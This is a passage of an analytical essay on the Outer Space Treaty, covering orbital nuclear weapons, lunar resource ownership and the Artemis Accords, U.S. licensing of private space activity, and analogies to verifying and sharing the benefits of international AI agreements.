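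The low path could take the weapon under the beams of the main American warning radars in the north, or around them by way of the South Pole. Its target would become clear only when the braking engine fired, about three minutes and 800 kilometres before impact. But carrying a warhead of one to three megatons this way took a very large rocket, and the weapon was much less accurate than an ordinary missile. McNamara thought the most likely targets were bomber bases, where a few minutes' less warning could keep aircraft from taking off. The United States had begun to use new over-the-horizon radars, which he expected to restore about 15 minutes of warning.

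By October 1967 Western observers had counted nine test flights since September 1966, including the successful one two days before the treaty's signing. The first two vehicles apparently exploded in orbit. Later ones launched eastwards from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and came down at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, just before completing a full orbit. The Americans knew the height of the orbit to within a few kilometres and its period to a fraction of a minute, but disagreed about the purpose of the flights. On 17 October a memo to Edward Welsh, head of the White House's space council, listed four possibilities and settled on practice for returning spacecraft from the Moon. Less than three weeks later McNamara announced that a weapon was more likely.

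McNamara said the tests did not break the agreement on weapons in space, because the Soviet Union had promised only not to put warheads in "full orbit". Memos filed with the transcript of his briefing show that other officials disliked this answer. Welsh pointed out the next day that Article IV does not mention a full orbit. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if someone brings it down early. He considered the tests lawful only because the vehicles carried no nuclear warhead, and thought the same flight with a warhead would be a breach.

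Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff agreed that the missing warhead was the main point, but he disputed that the vehicle was in orbit in the treaty's sense. He argued that the drafters had meant to stop states from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat. They had not restricted missiles, and he regarded the Soviet system as a kind of missile. The State Department took the same position in guidance to all its embassies, and added that even a test with a live warhead would not violate the treaty if the warhead did not complete an orbit. It also said that the United States would feel free to build such a system itself if it wanted one.

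Welsh seems to have interpreted the wording more accurately, although Keeny's reading was closer to its purpose. Their disagreement had little practical effect. Nobody expected Moscow to test with a live warhead, and a state that launched one in an attack would be starting a nuclear war, which would matter far more than a breach of Article IV.

Keeny was more worried that the government had not worked out how it would react if the Soviet vehicle flew a full orbit or more and there was no evidence of a nuclear warhead on board. The vehicle could plainly make several circuits, and by stressing the difference between a fractional and a full orbit, McNamara had implied that a longer flight would be a violation. He had also told reporters that the United States would observe any violation. Keeny advised colleagues to play the point down until the government had decided how to respond. In a statement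 he drafted for use in the Senate, he warned that accusations without proof would damage the treaty and make it look like a political weapon.

Washington therefore had both policy and legal reasons for not alleging a breach. The decision puzzled some allies. A West German disarmament official asked the American embassy why the United States had gone out of its way to announce that the system was legal.

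The Soviet Union suspended the tests in 1971, according to Buono. It kept 18 launchers on the ground until the early 1980s. The second strategic arms agreement, signed in 1979 but never in force, would have banned the system by name. Article IV still leaves room for similar weapons. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that flew most of the way around the world before releasing a glider towards a target.

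### The suspected Russian anti-satellite weapon

A nuclear weapon that stayed in orbit to attack satellites would be a much clearer breach. In February 2024 the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, Mike Turner, called on President Biden to declassify information about a serious threat to national security. The White House confirmed the next day that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. It said Russia had not deployed the weapon and that doing so would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Officials soon said the weapon was nuclear. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space.

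American officials have linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022. It orbits at an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres, in a high-radiation region that satellite operators mostly avoid. Russia says the satellite tests electronics under those conditions. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, replied in May 2024 that the radiation there was too low for the accelerated testing Russia had described. The United States has not claimed that the satellite carries a warhead. In April 2025 a commercial tracking company reported signs that the satellite had been tumbling, which suggested a fault, though another company thought it had since stabilised.

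This is close to the problem Keeny foresaw. Russia can lawfully develop the weapon and fly its components without a warhead. If it later launched the weapon with a warhead, other states might see no difference from outside. They would probably have to rely on intelligence from inside Russia, which a government can rarely publish in full without exposing its sources.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a state that was following the rule would refuse to reaffirm it. Russia replied that the proposal was a political stunt and that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. Russia had backed an amendment calling for this, but it failed.

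The veto is weak evidence of a violation, because the draft resolution would also have called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Article IV allows such development, so Russia could have had a legal reason to object, although it argued on other grounds. But the vote did show that a suspected party can block Security Council action if it is a permanent member. The treaty has no procedure for investigating the accusation.

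By mid-2026, no government had publicly shown that a nuclear weapon was in orbit. Barentine and Venkatesan, both astronomers, wrote that year that the major powers might already be deploying such weapons, but called the idea "speculative at best". They also count Starfish Prime, the American nuclear test of July 1962, as an earlier deployment, although the warhead exploded within minutes of launch. The test damaged satellites, so it is better evidence of what a Russian weapon could do than of deployment.

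### Interceptors in orbit

Article IV does not restrict American plans to shoot down missiles from space, as long as the interceptors are not nuclear. The idea goes back to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983. One of its projects, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit to hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. It needed thousands because satellites keep moving, so only hundreds would be over the Soviet Union at any moment. Another project, Excalibur, would have used a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers. Buono describes both as part of the same programme, but Article IV allowed Brilliant Pebbles, whereas stationing Excalibur's nuclear device in orbit would have been hard to defend.

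The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did ban space-based missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development and deployment of space-based interceptors as part of the missile shield now called Golden Dome. The Space Force awarded its first contracts for prototypes later that year. At the end of 2025 the programme was still in development and had no working layer of interceptors in orbit.

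If the United States deploys these interceptors, other governments will have to judge from a distance whether they are non-nuclear, as Washington now has to do with Cosmos 2553. They may also worry about attacks on satellites, which are lawful to prepare for, because an interceptor that can hit a missile can probably hit a satellite. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in 1978, when they tried to limit anti-satellite weapons. According to Buono, almost every missile and missile defence system seemed adaptable to attacking satellites, and neither side would accept the oversight needed to cover them all. Article IV avoided this problem by banning a much narrower class of weapon.

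### Why orbit seems to have stayed free of nuclear weapons

No nuclear weapon is known to have been in orbit since 1967. The treaty may have restrained the superpowers, or they may never have much wanted such a weapon.

The history of the Soviet bombardment system favours the second explanation. The United States read the treaty as allowing a fractional system, but it had considered and rejected one some years earlier because it was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller payload. The Soviet Union built a few launchers and later gave them up. Both governments lost interest in a weapon similar to the banned one, even though they thought it was legal. A bomb that stayed in orbit would have had many of the same faults, and an enemy could also have tracked it for months and prepared to destroy it. The American government had said it had no plans for orbital bombs before the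 treaty banned them.

Some evidence suggests that the treaty mattered too. In 1965 the Soviet news agency Tass boasted of an orbital missile that could strike on its first or any later orbit, but in November 1967 McNamara said that the vehicles had not gone beyond a fraction of an orbit. Moscow may have limited the flights out of respect for the treaty. It may also have found that one orbit was enough to test the braking engine and conveniently allowed a landing on Soviet soil. McNamara cited both the treaty and the military drawbacks as reasons why longer flights were unlikely.

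The lack of military value therefore explains most of the restraint, at least in the early decades. The treaty probably also discouraged either government from reconsidering. Each could assume that the other was not building orbital bombs, so neither had to start a programme as a precaution, and an official who wanted one would have had to justify breaking a treaty as well as spending the money. This effect would be hard to detect in the historical record.

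The Russian case could be a harder test of the treaty than the Cold War was. An orbital bomb was a poor way to attack a bomber base, but a nuclear explosion in orbit might disable many satellites at once, and armies now depend on large networks of small satellites that are difficult to destroy one by one. If Russia wants such a weapon but keeps it on the ground, the treaty will deserve more of the credit than it does for the Cold War, though Russia would also risk losing its own satellites if it used the weapon. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the weapon has stayed on the ground.

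### What outsiders can see of a training run

Other states can see a rocket launch but not the rocket's payload. They can see even less of the training of an AI model. Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, with its power lines and cooling equipment, and analysts can estimate how much electricity it uses, but no visible event marks the start of a training run. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer users' questions with an old one the next, while the building looks much the same. The product is a file that its owner can copy and move, so a later inspection of the data centre might find nothing.

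National technical means could therefore help find the places where training might happen, but verifying a limit on training would require checks inside them. The most detailed plan for such checks comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superhuman AI, possibly for decades.

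The draft limits training compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could freely carry out training runs of up to 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. Some existing models exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an American one.

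The coalition would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would first have to find the chips already in use, through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would also track each new chip from the factory onward. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

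By a rough calculation, this rule would make an illegal run slow on a single small cluster. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed, with low-precision numbers, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a violator could complete a run of 10²² operations, which requires approval, in about a week, but a run of 10²⁴ operations, which is illegal, would take about two years. To finish an illegal run much sooner, the violator would have to hide a much larger cluster or combine many small ones.

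Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were training models or only running existing ones. They would need continuing physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking, but engineers would still have to develop them. These checks would go far beyond the visits that Article XII allows, which have never been tested in practice. They would be closer to the safeguards on civilian nuclear power, in which inspectors track the material that a bomb would need.

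### Doubts about the draft

Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so new models trained just below the legal limit would become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues accept this and admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They would let the coalition change the limits and would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

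The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. A few people with modest equipment can work on an algorithm, whereas chips come from a small number of factories. Scher and colleagues propose checking on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. These methods might expose a large secret project, but they are much less dependable than counting chips, especially in a country where whistleblowers risk prison.

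Training a model is also hard to distinguish from running one. In reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves by practising tasks, the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which resembles ordinary use. Inspectors might need detailed access to tell the difference, and greater access could expose more commercial and military secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information, lost benefits from AI and some added risk of authoritarian power among the drawbacks of their plan. They also say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

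The superpowers could accept weak verification in 1967 because a small violation would have gained the violator little. In arguing for a halt to AI development, MIRI assumes by contrast that one successful secret project could be a disaster for everyone. A government that believed this would want near certainty that nobody was cheating, while one that did not would have little reason to open its data centres or give up the profits and military advantages of better models. Article IV did not require either superpower to give up anything it valued as much.

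The Outer Space Treaty's approach would better fit a narrower promise, such as an agreement between the United States and China never to let an AI model decide to launch nuclear weapons. Neither country could see inside the other's command system to check compliance, just as neither superpower could see inside the other's satellites. But neither seems to have much desire to give AI that decision, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A treaty could make that statement binding without inspections, though it would not slow the development of more capable models.

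## Non-appropriation and the benefit of all countries

Articles I and II make outer space open to every state and prohibit any state from owning it. They do not specify when a state's or company's use of a place amounts to ownership, and most later disputes about the two articles have been over this question.

### Article II word by word

Under Article II, outer space "is not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. To appropriate something is to take it as one's own and exclude others. The ban also prevents a private buyer from owning a plot on the Moon, although the word "national" might seem to allow it. Ownership of land depends on a government that will record the title and evict trespassers, and a government that did this on the Moon would be exercising sovereignty there.

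The first item on the list, a "claim of sovereignty", covers proclamations and flags planted to claim territory. "Use or occupation" rules out a slower way states have acquired territory on Earth, by settling a place, governing it and waiting for others to accept the fact. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) points out that first arrival doesn't justify exclusive use either. A country could run a Moon base for a century and have no better claim to the ground than when it started. The last phrase, "any other means", covers whatever the list leaves out, such as two space powers dividing the Moon between them by treaty.

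Article II imposes a full duty, because other governments can tell when a state has broken it. Its weakness is that it does not make clear whether "outer space, including the Moon" means only places or also the material in them.

### What Article I requires

The second paragraph of Article I gives all states the freedom to explore and use space, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". These are legal rights, and a state that blocked another's landing would be in breach. The first paragraph is harder to apply. It requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and makes these activities "the province of all mankind".

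Most of the treaty's duties are owed to other parties, but the duty to use space for the benefit of all countries is owed even to those that never joined, according to *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a master's thesis written in Vienna (Töpfer, 2026). During the negotiations, some delegations wanted to move the sentence containing this duty to the preamble, and India's delegate remarked that it did not seem to lay down a legal obligation. The Soviet delegation replied that it had been in the main text of the 1963 declaration, and it stayed in the main text of the treaty. Töpfer concludes from this history and from the word "shall" that the duty is binding, but it is less clear what it requires states to do.

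In July 1966 the British delegate asked what legal meaning the second phrase, "province of all mankind", had, and the records of the debate contain no answer. The subject of the sentence is the exploration and use of space, which suggests that "province" refers to an activity rather than a territory. On this reading, the activity belongs to everyone, but nobody owns space itself, not even mankind as a whole. Töpfer also cites the other official texts. The French word, *apanage*, means a prerogative, which supports her reading, but the Russian word can mean a possession, so the grammar is the better argument.

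From 1989, about thirty governments sent the UN their views on how to apply the paragraph. Chile wrote of a right to share in the benefits of space activities, and others asked for technology, training, data or money. Another group preferred voluntary cooperation and stressed each state's freedom and sovereignty. The United States wanted to study existing laws and agreements before drawing conclusions.

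In 1991 a group of developing countries proposed a declaration that would impose broad duties on states, including on technology transfer. COPUOS was deadlocked for three years, until Germany and France offered a milder text. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a compromise in 1996. Under the compromise, states should take particular account of the needs of developing countries, but they are "free to determine all aspects of their participation in international cooperation".

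The UN mostly helps poorer countries do things for themselves. Its programmes train engineers, arrange access to satellite data and research facilities, and advise governments on drafting space laws. Töpfer sees this help as the practical content of Article I and rejects the view that its promise to benefit all countries is merely an aspiration. But she also finds that states have never accepted a duty to share profits or hand over technology, and Haqq-Misra reports that legal scholars generally read the article the same way. A duty is hard to break if each state may choose how, how much and on what terms to fulfil it, so for a country hoping for a share of the proceeds, the promise is in practice an aspiration.

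### The equatorial states' claim to an orbit

In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, a group of equatorial states openly challenged Article II by claiming the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. The orbit is valuable because a satellite there can serve one region continuously. Its room is limited because satellites that are too close together can interfere with each other's signals.

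These states could argue that the orbit was not part of outer space, which the treaty does not define. They could also argue that the space powers were violating Article II, because a country that keeps a satellite in one position, and replaces it whenever it wears out, holds that position indefinitely by "use or occupation". Poorer countries might find the best positions taken by the time they could afford a satellite, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of equality in Article I.

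The first argument is weak. The orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, more than 300 times the height of the boundary proposed to COPUOS in 2025. If the orbit is in outer space, declaring that part of it belongs to a state is a "claim of sovereignty", which Article II rules out. The second argument is better, but it supports rules for sharing the positions among all countries, not ownership by the countries underneath. Colombia repeated the claim when it ratified the treaty in 2024, and ten states objected.

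### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle the status of materials. Its Article 11 makes the Moon "and its natural resources" the "common heritage of mankind". Gabrynowicz explains in *The "Province" and "Heritage" of Mankind Reconsidered* that the 1967 phrase is about activities, while the 1979 phrase is about physical things. The agreement left the details to an international regime, which its parties would set up once mining was about to become feasible. That regime would redistribute some of the gains.

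Developing countries most wanted the benefits of space to be shared. They held that every nation had a right to an equitable share of common resources. Much of international law was older than they were, and they argued that they were free to decide how it applied to them. The Soviet Union never accepted the idea of common heritage, partly because it considered the concept a product of bourgeois Roman law. American officials generally saw no difference between "common heritage" and the treaty's phrase "province of all mankind". Many Americans feared that such language would shut out private companies or force them to share what they mined with countries that had invested nothing.

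The agreement had the advantage of postponing detailed rules until governments knew what mining would involve. It also gave countries without rockets a reason to support those that had them. But a company raising money for a lunar mine would have had to tell its investors that a future conference would decide how much they could keep. The states most likely to mine had the most to lose, and they could avoid the problem by not joining. According to Haqq-Misra, none of the agreement's 17 parties has its own launch capability, and most scholars consider the agreement a failure.

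Nobody was mining the Moon in 1967 or in 1979, so timing does not explain the contrast between the two agreements. The Moon Agreement would have required the space powers to give up part of an income they hoped to earn, while the Outer Space Treaty required them only to renounce claims to land they did not hold.

Gabrynowicz thought her distinction could satisfy both sides. Companies would keep the materials they processed, and the space powers would let more countries take part in missions and training. Later practice has been fairly close to this, although developing countries had asked for more.

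### Who owns a tonne of lunar ice?

In 2015 the United States passed a law recognising private ownership of resources extracted in space, and other countries later passed similar laws. Suppose an American company drills in a lunar crater and extracts a tonne of ice to sell as drinking water or split into rocket fuel. If ice makes up a twentieth of the soil by weight, the company has to dig up 20 tonnes of ground to get it.

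Under the American law, the company owns the ice. Supporters can cite Article I, which gives states the freedom to "use" the Moon, since using a resource normally means consuming it. In 1966 the French delegate asked whether "use" included exploitation. According to Töpfer, the Soviet delegate replied that the treaty was to cover human activity on the Moon as a whole. That answer brings mining under the treaty's rules without clearly approving it. An analogy is fishing, where a trawler's owner owns the catch but none of the sea. Haqq-Misra also thinks that Article II does not necessarily prevent mining, as long as the miner doesn't claim the territory.

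Opponents can answer that the Moon consists of its materials, so removing tonnes of them must be appropriation by "any other means". Unlike fish stocks, a mined-out deposit of ice will not replenish itself for the next company. Opponents can also ask how the United States could have lunar property to grant, since a law granting rights on the Moon looks like the act of a sovereign. An American lawyer would probably reply that the law grants no rights to anything still in the ground and only requires American courts to treat the extracted ice as the company's property. Courts in other countries would be free to disagree.

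The case for owning the ice seems stronger, mainly because Article I allows use without excluding uses that consume a resource. The states that wanted a special rule for resources also had to write another treaty to get one. But this reasoning is less convincing for a whole deposit than for a tonne, because a company that took all the ice would make the crater worthless without changing its legal status.

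A company that drills in a lunar crater cannot sell or mortgage the crater, even after years of digging, because nobody owns the ground. Under Article VIII, the drill remains the company's property, and the United States keeps jurisdiction over the drill if it is on the American registry. Article VIII also protects the ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body", which might cover a shelter that the company built out of lunar soil. That is uncertain, because the article is about objects launched into space, and the soil was already on the Moon.

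The company cannot close the crater to others, since Article I guarantees free access to all areas. But a rival could not simply drive through the drilling site, because Article IX requires states to show due regard for other states' interests and to consult before an activity that could cause harmful interference. Official visitors under Article XII must also give notice, so that they do not disrupt normal operations. These rules give the company some protection for its work but no right to the place. In a small crater with one good deposit, that protection might keep competitors out as effectively as ownership would.

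### The Artemis Accords and safety zones

In 2020, the United States and seven other countries established the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon, Mars and beyond. According to NASA, signatories commit to explore peacefully and openly, share scientific data and avoid interfering with one another's activities. One way to avoid interference is a safety zone, an area around an operation where others are expected to give notice and coordinate their movements.

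Supporters can defend safety zones as a practical way of carrying out Article IX, because a newcomer can't show due regard for a drill without knowing where it is. Critics object that a zone could become a way of taking possession, a risk that depends largely on its size and how long it lasts. A zone with a radius of 200 metres covers about an eighth of a square kilometre, while one with a radius of 20 kilometres covers more than 1,250 square kilometres and could take in every deposit within reach. If the company kept renewing the larger zone, and its government protested at every visitor, the zone would be hard to distinguish from occupation. A zone is easier to reconcile with Article II if it lasts only as long as the hazard and lets others in after they have given notice.

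The Artemis Accords gained signatories quickly in 2026. Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) reported that Malta became the 65th in May and that Russia and China had not signed. NASA (2026) counted 76 signatories on 28 September, and Vietnam has since become the 78th.

The number of signatories has some legal weight, because the parties' practice in applying a treaty helps to settle its meaning when it shows that they agree. But 78 signatories are well short of the treaty's 118 parties, and Russia and China would be free to reject any interpretation the group adopted. The group's practice could still serve as evidence of what the treaty means, and it would be more persuasive once someone had run a mine inside a safety zone and let a competitor through.

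### COPUOS and the American declaration of 2026

COPUOS has also taken up space resources, but Russia and China can block a text there as easily as the United States can. A binding rule looks unlikely soon because the United States opposes further binding agreements on fundamental issues. Non-binding principles are more plausible. Progress on benefit-sharing has also been limited. The draft objectives for the stalled 2027 UN space conference included more sharing of the benefits of space but did not mention legal duties.

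On 3 November 2026 President Trump issued an "American Declaration of Freedom in Space", which asserts the right of Americans to develop and settle the solar system under American law. According to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026), it contains no new programmes, money or instructions to agencies. The declaration calls space itself the "province of all humans", whereas the treaty uses "province of all mankind" to describe the exploration and use of space.

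Americans could live on the Moon under American law without a breach of Article II, because Article VIII lets a state keep jurisdiction over its registered spacecraft and their personnel. A problem would arise if the United States also governed the land around them, for instance by registering settlers' plots.

### What states could hold in common in AI

In Article II, states gave up the right to claim territory that none of them held, and AI offers nothing quite like it. Companies own most of the leading models, the chips are in data centres on some state's territory, and much of the training data already has an owner. Declaring these things beyond ownership would mean expropriating them, which the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept. The nearest equivalent would be a promise about something nobody has yet, such as an undertaking not to use a future lead in AI to dominate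 other countries. As with Article II, states would find this easiest to sign before they knew which of them it would constrain. But a claim to lunar territory is public, whereas a state could hide a lead in AI or use it in ways that others would struggle to trace.

The distinction between activities and materials is more useful here. States could leave models and chips with their owners and still agree that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. Knowledge is probably the easiest thing to share, because one country's copy takes nothing away from another's. For example, developers could publish methods for testing whether a model is dangerous. Some research would have to stay private, because a paper on how to control a model may also help others build a more capable one.

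Access to the models themselves is harder to share. Each user takes up computing power, and the owner can cut off a whole country at any time. A developer can give up that control by publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but it can then no longer stop people from misusing the model.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would cause, recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. The purpose is to stop one group from gaining extreme power, so the proposal is closer in spirit to Article II than to the language of benefit in Article I. It is also narrower than Article I, because the hardware would go only to democracies, while Article I gives all states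 freedom of use "without discrimination of any kind".

An agreement to share the economic benefits of AI could follow Article I and include countries that did not join among its beneficiaries. But Article I has no mechanism for sharing benefits, so an agreement that borrowed nothing else would lack one too. The 1996 declaration did not supply one, because it lets each state choose its own terms of cooperation. Under a similar declaration for AI, states might offer subsidised computing time, courses for engineers and advice on writing AI laws. This would help governments that cannot evaluate models themselves, but it would do little for a country that had lost jobs and tax revenue to foreign AI companies.

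To help that country, the agreement would have to specify who pays, how much and to whom. The Moon Agreement suggests that the countries likely to pay would then not join unless they got something in return. Other countries might have something to offer if the leading AI powers wanted them to admit inspectors or refrain from training dangerous models.

### How fast AI progress could strain Article II

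AI could also make the non-appropriation rule harder to uphold in space itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. Industry could then grow very quickly and move beyond the Earth. There would be much to compete for, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and some materials that are scarce here are far more abundant on asteroids and other planets.

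A country or company with a temporary lead could take these resources first and become so much richer that nobody could catch up, without attacking anyone or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. The paper compares this to the growth of Russia, which expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. Modern Russia still owes much of its power to that land. The advantage might last even longer in other star systems, where the paper suggests the first settlers could hold off later arrivals relatively easily.

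The ice example shows how much of this could happen without an open breach of Article II. If a company may own what it extracts, the article doesn't limit how much it may take. Solar collectors could similarly fill the most useful orbits without anyone claiming to own them. Later arrivals would still have free access to every part of the Moon, even if earlier operators had already taken the ice. A rule to prevent this would have to address quantity, perhaps by limiting the share of a deposit or orbit that any one country's operators could use.

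The paper proposes agreeing on strong rules well in advance. If an exclusive grab clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. This partly answers the objection that a dominant state would ignore the law, because the law would only need to work before the state became dominant. But the proposal assumes that other governments would recognise the danger in time and risk a confrontation over resources they could not yet reach themselves.

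The paper's forecast may be wrong. Building industry on the Moon would probably require many slow or expensive experiments, and the paper accepts that AI would speed up research less in fields that depend on them. If building that industry takes several decades, states can adjust the rules as the first mines open. If it takes less than a decade, COPUOS may be too slow to help, since its non-binding declaration on sharing the benefits of space took eight years.

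## State responsibility for private companies

The treaty applies to a company that drills for lunar ice only through the company's government. Under Article VI, the United States would have to authorise an American mine and keep supervising it. If the miners fenced off their crater, other governments would complain to the US government. The rule was a compromise between the United States and the Soviet Union, which disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to operate in space.

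### The bargain behind Article VI

The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states because it opposed private business in most of its own economy and considered space strategically important. The United States wanted room for its companies, some of which already had plans for communications satellites, according to Inside Science's *To Boldly Go Where No Treaty Had Gone Before* (2017). Von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, sums up the compromise as "private activity but public responsibility". The Soviet Union accepted private companies on the condition that some state answered for whatever they did, and the United States accepted that companies would have no international standing of their own because their activities would still be legal. They wrote this compromise into the 1963 declaration, and Article VI repeats it almost word for word.

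Soviet lawyers could defend the result without approving of private enterprise. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* quotes two of them, Zhukov and Kolosov, who wrote that a state's decision to let companies operate in space was its "internal affair". They cared that states dealt with other states and never with businessmen.

The drafters of the treaty foresaw private actors in space. Article VI refers to "non-governmental entities", and companies were already involved in spaceflight. AT&T's Telstar, a privately owned communications satellite, had reached orbit in 1962, and the United States had set up the Comsat corporation to run satellite communications as a monopoly. Writers on technology policy sometimes overlook this. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from earlier technologies, argues that the drafters never expected non-state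 actors to have the resources for space exploration, and that the treaty does not account for companies such as SpaceX. Harding is right about cost and scale. In the 1960s spaceflight was so expensive and risky that only a few states could attempt it, and even the American government did not expect entrepreneurs to follow soon. The drafters provided for companies, but probably imagined a handful of them under close government control.

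### What a state answers for

Under general international law, a state is not usually responsible for what private parties do, although it may be responsible for failing to take reasonable care to stop them. Article VI instead treats a company's activity in space as a national activity, just as if a government agency had carried it out. If a company secretly put a nuclear weapon in orbit, then on a plain reading its state would have broken the treaty, even if the state had taken reasonable care to prevent it.

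A government that let its companies fly in space without any licensing system would breach Article VI even if every flight were harmless. Article VII deals separately with who pays for damage.

### Licensing an American satellite

A U.S. company that wants to photograph crops from orbit and transmit the pictures by radio needs three federal permissions, because Congress has divided the work among three agencies, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department licenses the camera, the Transportation Department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launch, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assigns the radio frequencies. Because nearly every satellite needs a radio, the FCC also uses its licence to control debris.

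On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted to replace its satellite rules with a new set called Part 100. The FCC (2026) calls the new process a "licensing assembly line", and *Ground Control to Major Reform* (Perry and Goel, 2026) sets out the steps. The company files a main form and technical schedules, on which it certifies that it meets the rules. Within 30 days the FCC must either publish the application or tell the company what is missing. Anyone may then object within 15 days, and the two sides get another 15 days for responses.

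If an application complies with the rules, the FCC presumes that approving it is in the public interest. The presumption does not apply in seven situations, including requests for waivers, foreign ownership and limited room on the frequencies. If the FCC has not decided within 60 days of the end of the comment period, it must tell the company why. A simple application could therefore be approved in little more than two months.

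The company may get a conditional licence before it finishes its plan for limiting debris and disposing of the satellite, but it cannot launch until the FCC approves the plan. Most licences will last 20 years. After launch, the FCC will supervise the company largely through licence conditions and reports. The company must ask permission for some changes to its system and share data on where the satellite is and where it is heading. As of July, the FCC had not announced when Part 100 would take effect.

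These changes loosen authorisation and slightly increase supervision. On 30 September the FCC loosened authorisation further by exempting space activities from certain federal environmental reviews (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*).

### Activities without a clear supervisor

None of the three agencies has general authority over what a company does in orbit. SpacePolicyOnline lists satellite servicing, commercial space stations, debris removal and fuel depots among the activities that do not fit the existing categories. Each would still need licences for its launch and radio use, but no agency is clearly responsible for deciding, for example, how close a repair craft may come to someone else's satellite.

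Mirror satellites are another example. In July 2026 Reflect Orbital, a private company, received permission to launch its first, which is meant to redirect sunlight. Tens of thousands more could follow over ten years, according to *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror* (Wall, 2026). Congress did not design any of the three licences to settle who may light up the night sky.

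Successive governments have tried to close the gap. In 2015 Congress asked the Obama administration for a plan, and the administration chose the Transportation Department as the supervisor. Republicans in Congress preferred the Commerce Department, and their bill nearly passed in 2018. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress a proposal as a House committee was about to take up a different bill. Both the proposal and the bill stalled.

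The second Trump administration has gone ahead without Congress on a Space Commerce Certification. Several agencies would assess a company's plans in a single review, with a presumption of approval and a decision generally within 120 days. The Commerce Department opened a pilot in August 2026. On 12 November it chose four companies from nearly 40 applicants, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot* (2026).

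Companies do not have to apply to the pilot, and its certificates have no direct legal effect, according to Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Article VI, under which private activities "shall require" authorisation. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, also warns that the scheme could add to companies' uncertainty.

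The United States can argue that its launch and radio licences already satisfy the treaty. This is reasonable for an ordinary communications satellite but less so for a lunar mine, where most of the work has nothing to do with launches or radio. Part 100 of the FCC's rules goes a little further, with a new type of licence for servicing craft and lunar missions. Operators must register with a tracking service at least 30 days before launch and share their planned path before they manoeuvre. The FCC would then know where a repair craft was going, though it might have no authority over what the craft did on arrival.

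### The Swarm satellites

In 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the FCC for permission to operate four experimental satellites called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter of the size of a standard small satellite. The FCC refused in December because it doubted that anyone could reliably track such small objects. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without authorisation from any government regulator.

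An Indian rocket needed no American launch licence, so the FCC was the main American check on the flight. Spaceflight, the company that arranged the launch, had relied on its customers to get their own licences. The FCC learned of the launch only in March, according to In Compliance Magazine. It then suspended its permission for four more Swarm satellites, which it had granted after the launch, while it considered whether the company was fit to hold a licence.

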